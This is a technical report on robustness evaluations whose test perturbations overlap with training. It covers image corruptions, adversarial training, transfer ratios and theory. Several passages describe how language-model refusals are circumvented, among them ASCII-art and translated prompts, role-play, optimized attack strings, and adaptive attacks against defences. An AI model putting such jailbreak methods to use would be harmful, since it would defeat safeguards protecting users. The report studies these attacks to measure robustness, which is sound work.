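# Robustness evaluations that share a perturbation family with training

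## What a perturbation family is and how a test can share one with training

A robustness evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model keeps working when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a poor camera sensor adds grain, and a forbidden request is still forbidden after someone translates it into another language. Developers train models to cope with such changes and then test whether the training worked. Often the test uses the same kind of change as the training, or one very close to it, which makes a good score weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

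In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started with a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise, which is random variation added independently to each pixel. Then they tested it on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs that includes Gaussian noise at the same five strengths used in training. Accuracy rose from 29% to 67% on the noisy pictures but went from 46% to 45% on pictures with artificial fog.

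The average over all fifteen corruption types hides this split. Noise training raised that average from 39.2% to 49.2%, slightly above the 48.3% scored by AugMix, a rival method meant to keep the test's corruptions out of training. Without the three noise types, AugMix leads with 50.4%, compared with 45.2% for the noise-trained model and 42.3% for the untreated ResNet-50. About three quarters of the ten-point gain came from the three noise types. Rusak and colleagues disclosed the overlap by putting brackets around every score for which a test corruption had also appeared in training, and they printed the average without noise beside the full average.

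### Perturbations, families and severity

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer or behaviour. Adding grain to the dog photograph is a perturbation, but painting a cat over the dog is not, because it changes the correct answer. A perturbation of text should preserve its meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a chatbot that censors a forbidden word in plain English but supplies the harmful information when a user draws the word in ASCII art (a picture made of keyboard characters). The two prompts mean the same thing, so the chatbot should treat them the same way.

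A perturbation family is a set of perturbations that one mechanism produces, such as added noise, blur, pixel changes below a fixed bound, or translated prompts. Severity is the strength of a perturbation within its family, such as the amount of noise or the width of a blur.

The boundary between perturbation families is partly a matter of judgement, and that judgement can decide the result. The model in the opening case trained only on Gaussian noise, yet its accuracy rose from 27% to 65% on shot noise (the grain that comes from the discreteness of light) and from 24% to 64% on impulse noise (scattered wrong-coloured pixels). Someone who counts these as new families would conclude that the training carried over almost perfectly. It seems safer to count all three as one family, since each scatters errors over individual pixels.

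Perturbations also differ in how they are chosen. A corruption is drawn at random, without regard to the model, while an adversarial attack is a perturbation that a person or algorithm found by searching for one that makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to each for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y. Corruption robustness is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a set of corruptions c. Adversarial robustness is the worst case, the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over every change δ within a small budget.

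The same kind of perturbation can be generated at random or optimized to cause errors. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built both versions of a snow effect for photographs. Random snow had little effect on the classifiers. When an algorithm tuned the brightness and direction of the flakes against the classifier, light snow caused more errors than heavy random snow.

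With language models, the attack is usually a prompt. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, for instance by defeating its refusals. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates that people copy from one another, and others are found by searching for prompts that work against a particular model. An adaptive attack is designed to beat the specific defence under test. According to NIST, one research team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences against adversarial examples.

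### How models train on perturbations

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training inputs. The developer adds noise to a picture, or crops or recolours it, keeps the original label, and trains as usual. The noise training in the opening case was data augmentation.

Adversarial training replaces random alterations with attacks, which it generates against the model as the model learns. The developer first fixes a set S of permitted changes. If S is an L∞ ball of radius ε, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If S is an L2 ball of radius ε, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then searches S in repeated steps. At each step, it computes which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, and changes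 the image that way. If the result is outside S, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The model trains on the images PGD finds, with their correct labels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, and E for the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If a model solves this problem well, no permitted change can raise its loss by much. This guarantee covers only changes in S, so it excludes fog, rotation and blur unless the developer puts them into S.

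Even within S, the score depends on the search method. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against a seven-step PGD search with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. Its robust accuracy, the share of perturbed inputs it classified correctly, was 50.0% under the same seven-step search, 45.8% under a twenty-step search of the same ball, and 56.1% under a one-step attack.

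Refusal training is the counterpart for language models. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with full answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe this as teaching the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They found it effective against openly malicious prompts but brittle when the user hides the intent, as many attack prompts do. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI has moved to a method that grades the safety of the model's output rather than the prompt.

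### ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test

Much of the evidence about images comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. The types fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
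| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic warping, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some papers report plain accuracy on these images, and others report the mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better. To compute it, one adds up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of a corruption, divides by the same sum for AlexNet (an older network used as the baseline), and averages the results over the 15 corruption types. The division adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions, since fog, for example, is harder than a change of brightness. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which means its error rates average roughly three quarters of AlexNet's.

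The test corruptions are supposed to be unknown at training time. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them, ask anyone who does to say so clearly, and warn that fitting the corruption types directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. But they permit training on other distortions and give uniform noise as an example, which is hard to tell apart from some of the noise in the test.

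They also supplied four extra corruptions, one per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation), so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, object that these four resemble the test corruptions too closely for this. Results from Rusak and colleagues support the objection, at least for noise. Training a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which is not among the fifteen test corruptions, raised its accuracy from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 27% to 58% on shot noise, while its accuracy on fog stayed at 46%.

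*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, still uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 because that level alters the pictures too drastically. This is a reasonable concern for any severity scale. If snow hides the dog in a picture, the model can no longer find the correct answer there, so the change no longer counts as a perturbation.

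### Ways a test can share a family with training

A held-out family is one that played no part in training or in the choice of the model and its settings. A test can fall short of that in several ways, some much easier to spot than others:

- The test repeats the training perturbations themselves, as with Gaussian noise in the opening case, which makes it a matched test.
- The test leaves out the exact training perturbations but keeps ones with similar effects, which makes it a look-alike test; Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture during training gives something close to motion blur.
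- The test searches the same perturbation set with the same attack algorithm, which can hide a total failure: Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε overfitted to those attacks and had no robustness to PGD.
- The researchers tune their settings on the test families, as in *Uniformity First* (2025), a method for adapting image models to corrupted inputs, whose settings came from four of ImageNet-C's corruption types and then served for the others.
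- The family was already in the pretraining data, which Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue is now true of most ImageNet-C corruptions, because image collections scraped from the web contain plenty of blur and JPEG artefacts.

Researchers who study adversarial attacks commonly use the same perturbation family for training and testing. Kang and colleagues complained that defences are mostly tested against the same bounded pixel attacks used to train the models, and that the resulting assessments are too optimistic.

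By the strict definition, even the twelve non-noise corruptions in the opening case are not quite held out, because Rusak and colleagues compared several noise strengths by their ImageNet-C scores and kept the best-scoring ones. The effect is probably small, since they had only one setting to choose, but it can only have made the result look better.

### The raw gap and the transfer ratio

The obvious way to measure the damage is to subtract:

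raw gap = matched score − held-out score

The trouble is that the held-out test may simply be harder. Its low score would then reflect the difficulty of the pictures, and the training would have little to do with it. The remedy is to run both tests on an untreated model as well, one without the robustness training but otherwise as similar as possible, and to compare gains:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out families ÷ gain on matched families

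Each gain is the treated model's score minus the untreated model's score on the same test. For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, so the gain is the amount by which that rate falls. A ratio of 1 means that the whole improvement carried over to the held-out families, 0 means that none did, and a negative ratio means that the training made the model worse on them. The ratios in this report are calculated from published tables.

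An invented example shows how far the two measures can come apart.

| | Matched, untreated | Matched, treated | Held out, untreated | Held out, treated | Raw gap | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30 points | 0.25 |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 0.75 |

After training, the two models have the same scores and the same gap, but the gap means little without the scores from before training. Model A gained 40 points on the matched test and only 10 on the held-out one, so three quarters of its improvement did not carry over. Model B started at 20% on its held-out test and gained 30 points there, against 40 on the matched test, and most of its remaining gap existed before training.

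*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines relative robustness as the direct effect of an intervention on accuracy under a shift in the data, which is close to the numerator of the transfer ratio. It also defines effective robustness as the accuracy under shift beyond what would be expected from the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Neither measure requires a matched test, so neither shows how much a matched test would have overstated the gain.

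The ratio becomes unstable when the matched gain is small, and it treats a ten-point gain from a base of 20% as equal to one from a base of 80%. It also requires separate scores for the trained family and the rest, which a single benchmark average does not provide. Some papers do report them. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which presents a method that adds noise to patches of the training images, reports mCE with and without the noise corruptions to check whether the gains came from noise alone.

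In the opening case, the untreated ResNet-50 scored 29% on Gaussian noise and 42.3% on the non-noise corruptions, a raw gap of minus 13 points. Noise training raised accuracy by about 38 points on Gaussian noise and 2.9 points on the rest, which moved the gap to plus 22 and gives a transfer ratio of 0.08. Rusak and colleagues also trained a version at one heavier noise strength, which did worse on Gaussian noise (58%) but better on everything else (47.1%), for a ratio of about 0.17. They considered even this much carry-over surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found none from one type of noise to other corruptions. The choice of family boundary matters more than any of these differences. If shot noise were the held-out family, the first noise-trained model's ratio would be 1.0.

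## What theory says about robustness carrying over between families

About 8% of the noise-trained ResNet-50's gain carried over to the non-noise corruptions, and nobody could have predicted that figure. Theory gives a definite answer only when the training family includes every perturbation in the test family. For other cases, there are proofs that robustness to two families can be incompatible, and bounds that depend on how far each family moves the model's internal features.

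### When one family lies inside another

Write A(x) for the set of altered inputs that family A allows from an input x, including x itself. The robust risk of a classifier f under A is

R_A(f) = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E averages over inputs x with labels y. An input therefore counts as an error if even one permitted alteration fools the classifier. R_B is the same quantity for family B.

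If B(x) lies inside A(x) for every x, then R_B(f) ≤ R_A(f), because a maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger. If B also allows some alterations that A does not, a classifier that makes no errors under A can still have a risk as high as 1 under B, because its answers at points that A never reaches do not affect its risk under A. Real training may never produce such a classifier, but a low risk under A cannot rule it out.

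The L∞ and L2 balls usually used for pixel perturbations each contain only a much smaller ball of the other type. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The standard L∞ ball has a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. An L2 perturbation can change a single colour value by its full length, so an L2 ball fits inside the L∞ ball only if its radius is at most 0.031. Researchers often test at an L2 radius of 0.5, and a guarantee for the L∞ ball covers only one sixteenth of that radius. The corners of the L∞ ball are much further out, because changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an L2 length of √3072 × 0.031 = 1.74, more than three times the test radius. In the other direction, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

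Guaranteeing robustness in two balls covers somewhat more. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, combined the L∞ ball with an L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. With an L1 radius of 12 and an L∞ radius of 8/255, the shortest perturbation outside both balls has an L2 length of about 0.22, still less than half of 0.5. For an affine classifier, the guarantee extends to every point on a straight line between the two balls, because the decision boundary is flat and a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses the space between them. This raises the guaranteed L2 radius to a little over 0.6. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021), Croce and Hein call the extension only "at least plausible" for ordinary neural networks.

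Robustness can also appear to carry over to a new family when the training family already contains many of the new attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which searches for attacks within a fixed perceptual distance, measured by comparing two images' features in a neural network. They reported robustness to several attacks that they had not used in training. But *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the perturbations covered by perceptual training include a large portion of those test attacks. The paper calls a test family "unforeseen" only if it includes every perturbation in the training family plus others.

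### Families that exclude each other

A developer might hope to solve the problem by training on both families. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data this cannot work. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, equally likely, and d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, so it is a single strong clue.
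- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Each is a very weak clue, but their sum is a good one.

With α = 2, the sign of the sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time. If d is 3,072, η is only 0.036.

Either clue resists one family and fails under the other. A small L∞ change cannot flip x₀, but it can shift all the weak features at once. A small L1 change can flip x₀ and then has little left for the others. Tramèr and Boneh set the L∞ budget at 2η and the L1 budget at 2, and the proof goes as follows:

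1. The L∞ attack subtracts 2yη from each weak feature. Their mean moves from yη to −yη, so they now look exactly like those of the opposite class, while x₀ stays as it was.
2. The L1 attack replaces x₀ with −x₀ and leaves the weak features alone.
3. An input of class +1 after the L∞ attack has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An input of class −1 after the L1 attack has the same mixture. No classifier can tell the two apart, although their correct labels differ.
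4. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this mixture, and q the probability that it does so on the reverse mixture. Its accuracy is ½(1 + p − q) under the L∞ attack and ½(1 + q − p) under the L1 attack, and the two always add up to 1.

The worst attacks in each family are at least as damaging as these two, so the average robust risk is at least one half, which is no better than always predicting +1.

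A second theorem pairs L∞ changes with small rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, x₀ is slightly noisy, and the spatial attack can move x₀ to any of N positions, which hides it among the weak features. The attacker can then make the input look almost as if x₀ had indicated the wrong class, with a discrepancy that shrinks like 1/√N. The average risk is therefore at least ½ − O(1/√N). For shifts of up to three pixels (N = 49), with α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10%, one under the L∞ attack and the other under the spatial attack, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error over the two.

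Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so they also trained networks on real images. On CIFAR-10, they used an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255. They trained one model on the stronger of the two attacks for each image. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Training | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
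| L∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The transfer ratio is 0.23 from L∞ to L1 and 0.81 from L1 to L∞, far more than containment alone would guarantee. The largest L1 ball inside the L∞ ball has only one five-hundredth of the tested L1 radius, and the largest L∞ ball inside the L1 ball has about one sixth of the tested L∞ radius. Containment is enough for robustness to carry over, but it clearly wasn't necessary for these networks.

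The results also suggest that CIFAR-10 differs from the constructed distribution. If attackers could swap the classes as in the proof, no model could average more than 50% over the two families, however many classes there were. The model trained on both averaged 64.1%. That figure is an upper limit on its true robustness, since stronger attacks might exist, but it is well above 50%. Training on both still involved a tradeoff, because the score in the last column could have reached 66.2% if the families had not competed at all.

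Almost no robustness carried over between L∞ perturbations and rotations and shifts. The L∞-trained model scored about 9% on rotations and shifts, against 5.9% for the untreated model, and the model trained on rotations and shifts scored 0% under L∞ attacks. Yet a model trained on both reached 65.7% against the worse of the two. A transfer ratio near zero therefore does not show that two families are incompatible, since it may only mean that training on one did not require robustness to the other.

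The trade-off was sharper on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Separate models reached 91.1% against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best model trained on all three scored 52.4% against the worst of them. Gradient masking contributed to the problem. It occurs when a model that isn't robust gives the attacker's search no gradient to follow. The L∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left most pixels with a gradient of zero. It scored 78.1% under L2 attacks that follow the gradient and 14.0% under one that does not. Anyone who tests a held-out family only with gradient-based attacks could mistake a score like 78.1% for excellent transfer.

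A model trained on two perturbation families can still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with a partial L∞ change, each within a reduced budget. Accuracy was 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had to choose one family per picture, and it fell to 62.6% and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about three points. This fits their proof that, for linear classifiers, mixing L∞ and L1 changes is no stronger than using either family alone.

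### A bound based on the model's features

The exclusion theorems are about what any classifier could achieve. Dai and colleagues instead bound how much worse a given model can do when the attacker's family is larger than expected. They call the training family S and the test family T, with S strictly inside T, and split the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier g on top of it. The variation of h over a family N is

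V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

or, in words, the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. With L_S and L_T for the expected worst-case losses, the bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output, and σ limits how fast the output can change with the features. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the largest feature distance within T. If that distance is small, the losses on the two inputs can differ only slightly, because ρ and σ limit how much the loss can change with the features.

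However, the right-hand side depends on T, which the developer does not know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an "expansion function", an increasing function s with s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor under consideration. Reducing variation over the training family then also lowers the bound for the test family. They prove that such a function exists for linear features when the families are Lp balls, provided there is a limit on how unevenly the features stretch different directions. In general, no such function exists if S contains only the unaltered input, because variation over S is then always zero, whatever the model does on other inputs. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each training family and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation over larger Lp families.

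They then added the variation over S to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each test on a larger family also includes the original training attack. The spatial attack warps the picture slightly, and the last column adds a recolouring attack to all the others.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Training attack | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | All |
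|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, 0.5 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, 8/255 | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The scores on the training attack hardly moved, so a matched test would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The improvement came with a ten-point drop in the L∞ model's accuracy on unaltered images, and 12.6% against all the attacks is still a poor score. The penalty worked better with perceptual adversarial training. Doubling the radius of that method's training set raised accuracy against a union of four attacks from 2.1% to 27.8%, but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 71.6%. Keeping the smaller radius and adding the penalty gave 24.9% against the union and 85.1% on unaltered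 images, although accuracy on the L∞ and L2 attacks fell by about seven points each.

A newer bound drops the requirement that one family contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, showed that the gap in loss between any two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a term that shrinks with sample size. Each distance measures how far one attack can move the model's class scores from their values on the unaltered input. They penalized this distance for the training attack alone and tested an L2-trained CIFAR-10 model on twelve attacks, including the one used in training. The penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy rose by about 17 points on each of the spatial and recolouring attacks, which together accounted for three fifths of the average gain, and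 fell slightly on three others.

Neither bound is much help in estimating how much loss to expect. According to the 2022 paper, its bound can be quite loose and may predict unforeseen loss badly. The more useful idea is probably that distance in feature space matters more than distance in pixels. Mintun and colleagues also rely on this idea when they use a perceptual distance to predict errors on corruptions.

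### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can reduce its variation to zero by computing the same features for every input, but such a model is useless. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) start from this extreme in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. A constant classifier can't be fooled into changing its answer, but it also keeps that answer when the true label changes, a failure they call an invariance-based adversarial example. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It withstands most small L∞ changes, but rounding can make an image that people read as a 4 identical to a 1.

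Such a change alters the correct answer, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used so far, but it can still lie inside the ball on which the developer trained. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why choosing a better radius does not fix this. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different true label. Pixel distance does not match human judgement, so some changes larger than ε* leave the true label the same. A model trained with a radius below ε* may still fail on these larger but harmless changes, while a model trained with a radius above ε* will keep the old label on a picture that now shows something else. A distance that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues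 prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Researchers used MNIST and 40 human judges to test whether a perturbation within the allowed budget can change the digit a person sees. An algorithm moved each digit towards a similar-looking digit of another class, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the judges changed their label on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the manual ones. One of the classifiers had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy within that budget. On the automatic examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time. On the manual examples, it agreed with the humans only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the budget. A test that uses the same perturbation family as training makes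 the same assumption, so it would report 96% accuracy on the automatic examples.

Robust training seems to be part of the cause. Among the automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.3 that changed the judges' labels, an undefended network agreed with the judges on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none, though there were only about twenty such examples. The effect also extended beyond the training radius, where ordinary adversarial robustness largely stops. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing examples at 0.3 and above. Adding rotations and shifts to the training helped, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

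It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an L∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and note that some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which is large enough for a perturbation to turn one class into another. They did not measure how often labels change at the usual 8/255.

### Learning without knowing the family

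Learning theorists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which the developer does not know the perturbation set. The case where the set is known is now well understood. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that if the learner knows which alterations each input allows, robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, even for the worst possible choice of alterations. But *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) argues that the perturbation type "realistically cannot be known by the learner".

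*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that don't know the perturbation set but have access to an attacker. In the first setting, the learner can submit any classifier and labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that no permitted alteration fools the classifier or returns one that does. Robust learning is then possible exactly when the class of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. This condition is demanding, since even simple rules of the form "answer yes above some threshold" on a number line have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

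A perfect oracle must also have the perturbation set built into it, so someone still has to know the set. For real attack programs, which are imperfect, Montasser and colleagues guarantee low error only against future attacks by the same program, provided it does not adapt. In their remaining setting, the learner watches a real attacker and updates after each successful attack, and the total number of successes is bounded. None of these results guarantees robustness to a perturbation family that was neither specified in advance nor encountered by the learner.

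There is even less theory for language models. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that append a string of optimized text to a prompt. For a simplified model with linear attention, it derives a robustness bound that depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the attack lengths in testing and training. If attackers make their strings four times as long, a developer can keep the same bound by doubling the length used in training. This result is encouraging, but it covers only changes in severity within one family. For image models, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that robustness learned at one attack strength generalizes poorly to others.

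Translated prompts, role-play and ASCII art have no common measure of size, so there is no obvious ball around a request and no containment to check. The exclusion argument could in principle apply to them, but only if harmful requests altered in one way were indistinguishable from harmless requests altered in another. This might happen when a user hides a dangerous question inside an innocent-looking exercise. How often real prompts overlap like this can't be derived from these theorems and has to be measured.

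## Experiments that leave one image corruption out of training

The theorems leave most pairs of perturbation families undecided, so researchers have to measure how much robustness carries over. The cleanest way to do this with image corruptions is to leave one out of training and then test on it. If c is that corruption, the experiment compares the accuracy of three models on the same pictures, all altered by c:

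- A₀, for a model without robustness training
- A₁, for a model trained on every corruption in a collection except c
- A₂, for a model trained on the whole collection, including c

The transfer ratio for c is then (A₁ − A₀) / (A₂ − A₀).

In these experiments, the matched and held-out gains come from the same pictures. If c makes some of them unreadable, it limits A₁ and A₂ alike, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the difference between them. When the gains come from different tests, such as noise and fog, a low ratio may only mean that there was less room for improvement on fog. The main weakness of leaving out one corruption is that similar ones usually stay in the training set. An experiment that leaves out shot noise but keeps impulse noise is a look-alike test, and its ratio is more likely to be too high than too low.

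Many researchers do not test on corruptions left out of training. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counted 18 studies that trained on corruptions, and in 10 of them the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones.

### Near-chance accuracy on an unseen noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people and networks could do the same task. Observers in a laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose a category. The researchers also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on corrupted pictures, at first with one corruption per network.

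Each of these specialised networks beat the human observers by a large margin on its own corruption. On the other corruptions, the networks did slightly better in a few cases, and worse in some, than a network trained on ordinary colour pictures. The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random value from a fixed range to every pixel. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

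Networks trained on pairs of corruptions, one of which was always uniform noise, improved in accuracy on the trained corruptions and on a few absent from training. But these networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the longer schedule. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the extra training may account for most of the improvement.

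They then trained two networks on all but one corruption, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight corruptions they were trained on, but scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out, while a specialised network scored above 70%. The transfer ratio is at most about 0.12, even if the untreated network was exactly at chance. This is surprisingly low for a look-alike test, since the other kind of noise stayed in training both times.

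Geirhos and colleagues always converted images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The test on uniform noise therefore involved three changes at once, which may have contributed to the result.

### The MNIST-C experiment

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied the same design to 31 corruptions of MNIST's handwritten digits, including noise, blur, weather effects, geometric changes and lines drawn across the digit. They trained a small convolutional network on clean digits, then trained it further on corrupted ones. Average accuracy on the tested corruption was 90.4% after training on clean digits alone, 91.7% after further training on the other 30 corruptions, and 98.0% after further training on all 31. The transfer ratio is about 0.17.

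Their published benchmark keeps 15 of the 31 corruptions, chosen to be varied and difficult for networks. The table shows accuracy on each of the 15, sorted by how much training on the other corruptions helped.

| Tested corruption | No corruption training | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on all 31 | Change from training on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% | +31.1 |
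| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% | +6.8 |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% | +4.9 |
| Zigzag | 91.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% | +4.3 |
| Glass blur | 94.0% | 96.1% | 96.6% | +2.1 |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 94.7% | 97.6% | +1.0 |
| Dotted line | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.7 |
| Rotation | 93.7% | 94.3% | 97.4% | +0.6 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 95.8% | 97.6% | +0.6 |
| Spatter | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.0 |
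| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | −0.2 |
| Shear | 97.7% | 96.9% | 98.2% | −0.8 |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.8% | −2.3 |
| Scale | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% | −10.6 |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% | −16.1 |

Over these 15 corruptions, the three averages are 90.7%, 92.2% and 97.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.22. The positive result depends on translation, which shifts the digit within the frame. Over the other fourteen, training on every corruption except the tested one gave a mean about 0.6 points lower than training without corruptions.

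Dropping only the largest gain is a little unfair, though. If we also drop the two largest losses, the remaining twelve rise by an average of 1.5 points, about a third of the 4.5 points they gain from training on all 31. I read the table as showing that transfer is typically modest, with a few large gains and losses.

The effect of leaving a corruption out is also hard to predict from how the corruption looks. Leaving fog out did no harm, presumably because related changes such as frost, snow and low contrast stayed in training. Scale and translation are both geometric changes, and shear and rotation stayed in training when either was left out, but accuracy rose by 31 points on one and fell by 11 on the other. The stripe corruption inverts the pixel values in a vertical band, and accuracy on it fell by 16 points even though the training included fully inverted digits. Accuracy on clean digits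 hardly changed (99.2% before, 99.1% after), so general damage to the network doesn't explain these losses. The corruptions aren't inherently hard either, since training on any one of them alone gave at least 98.6% accuracy on it.

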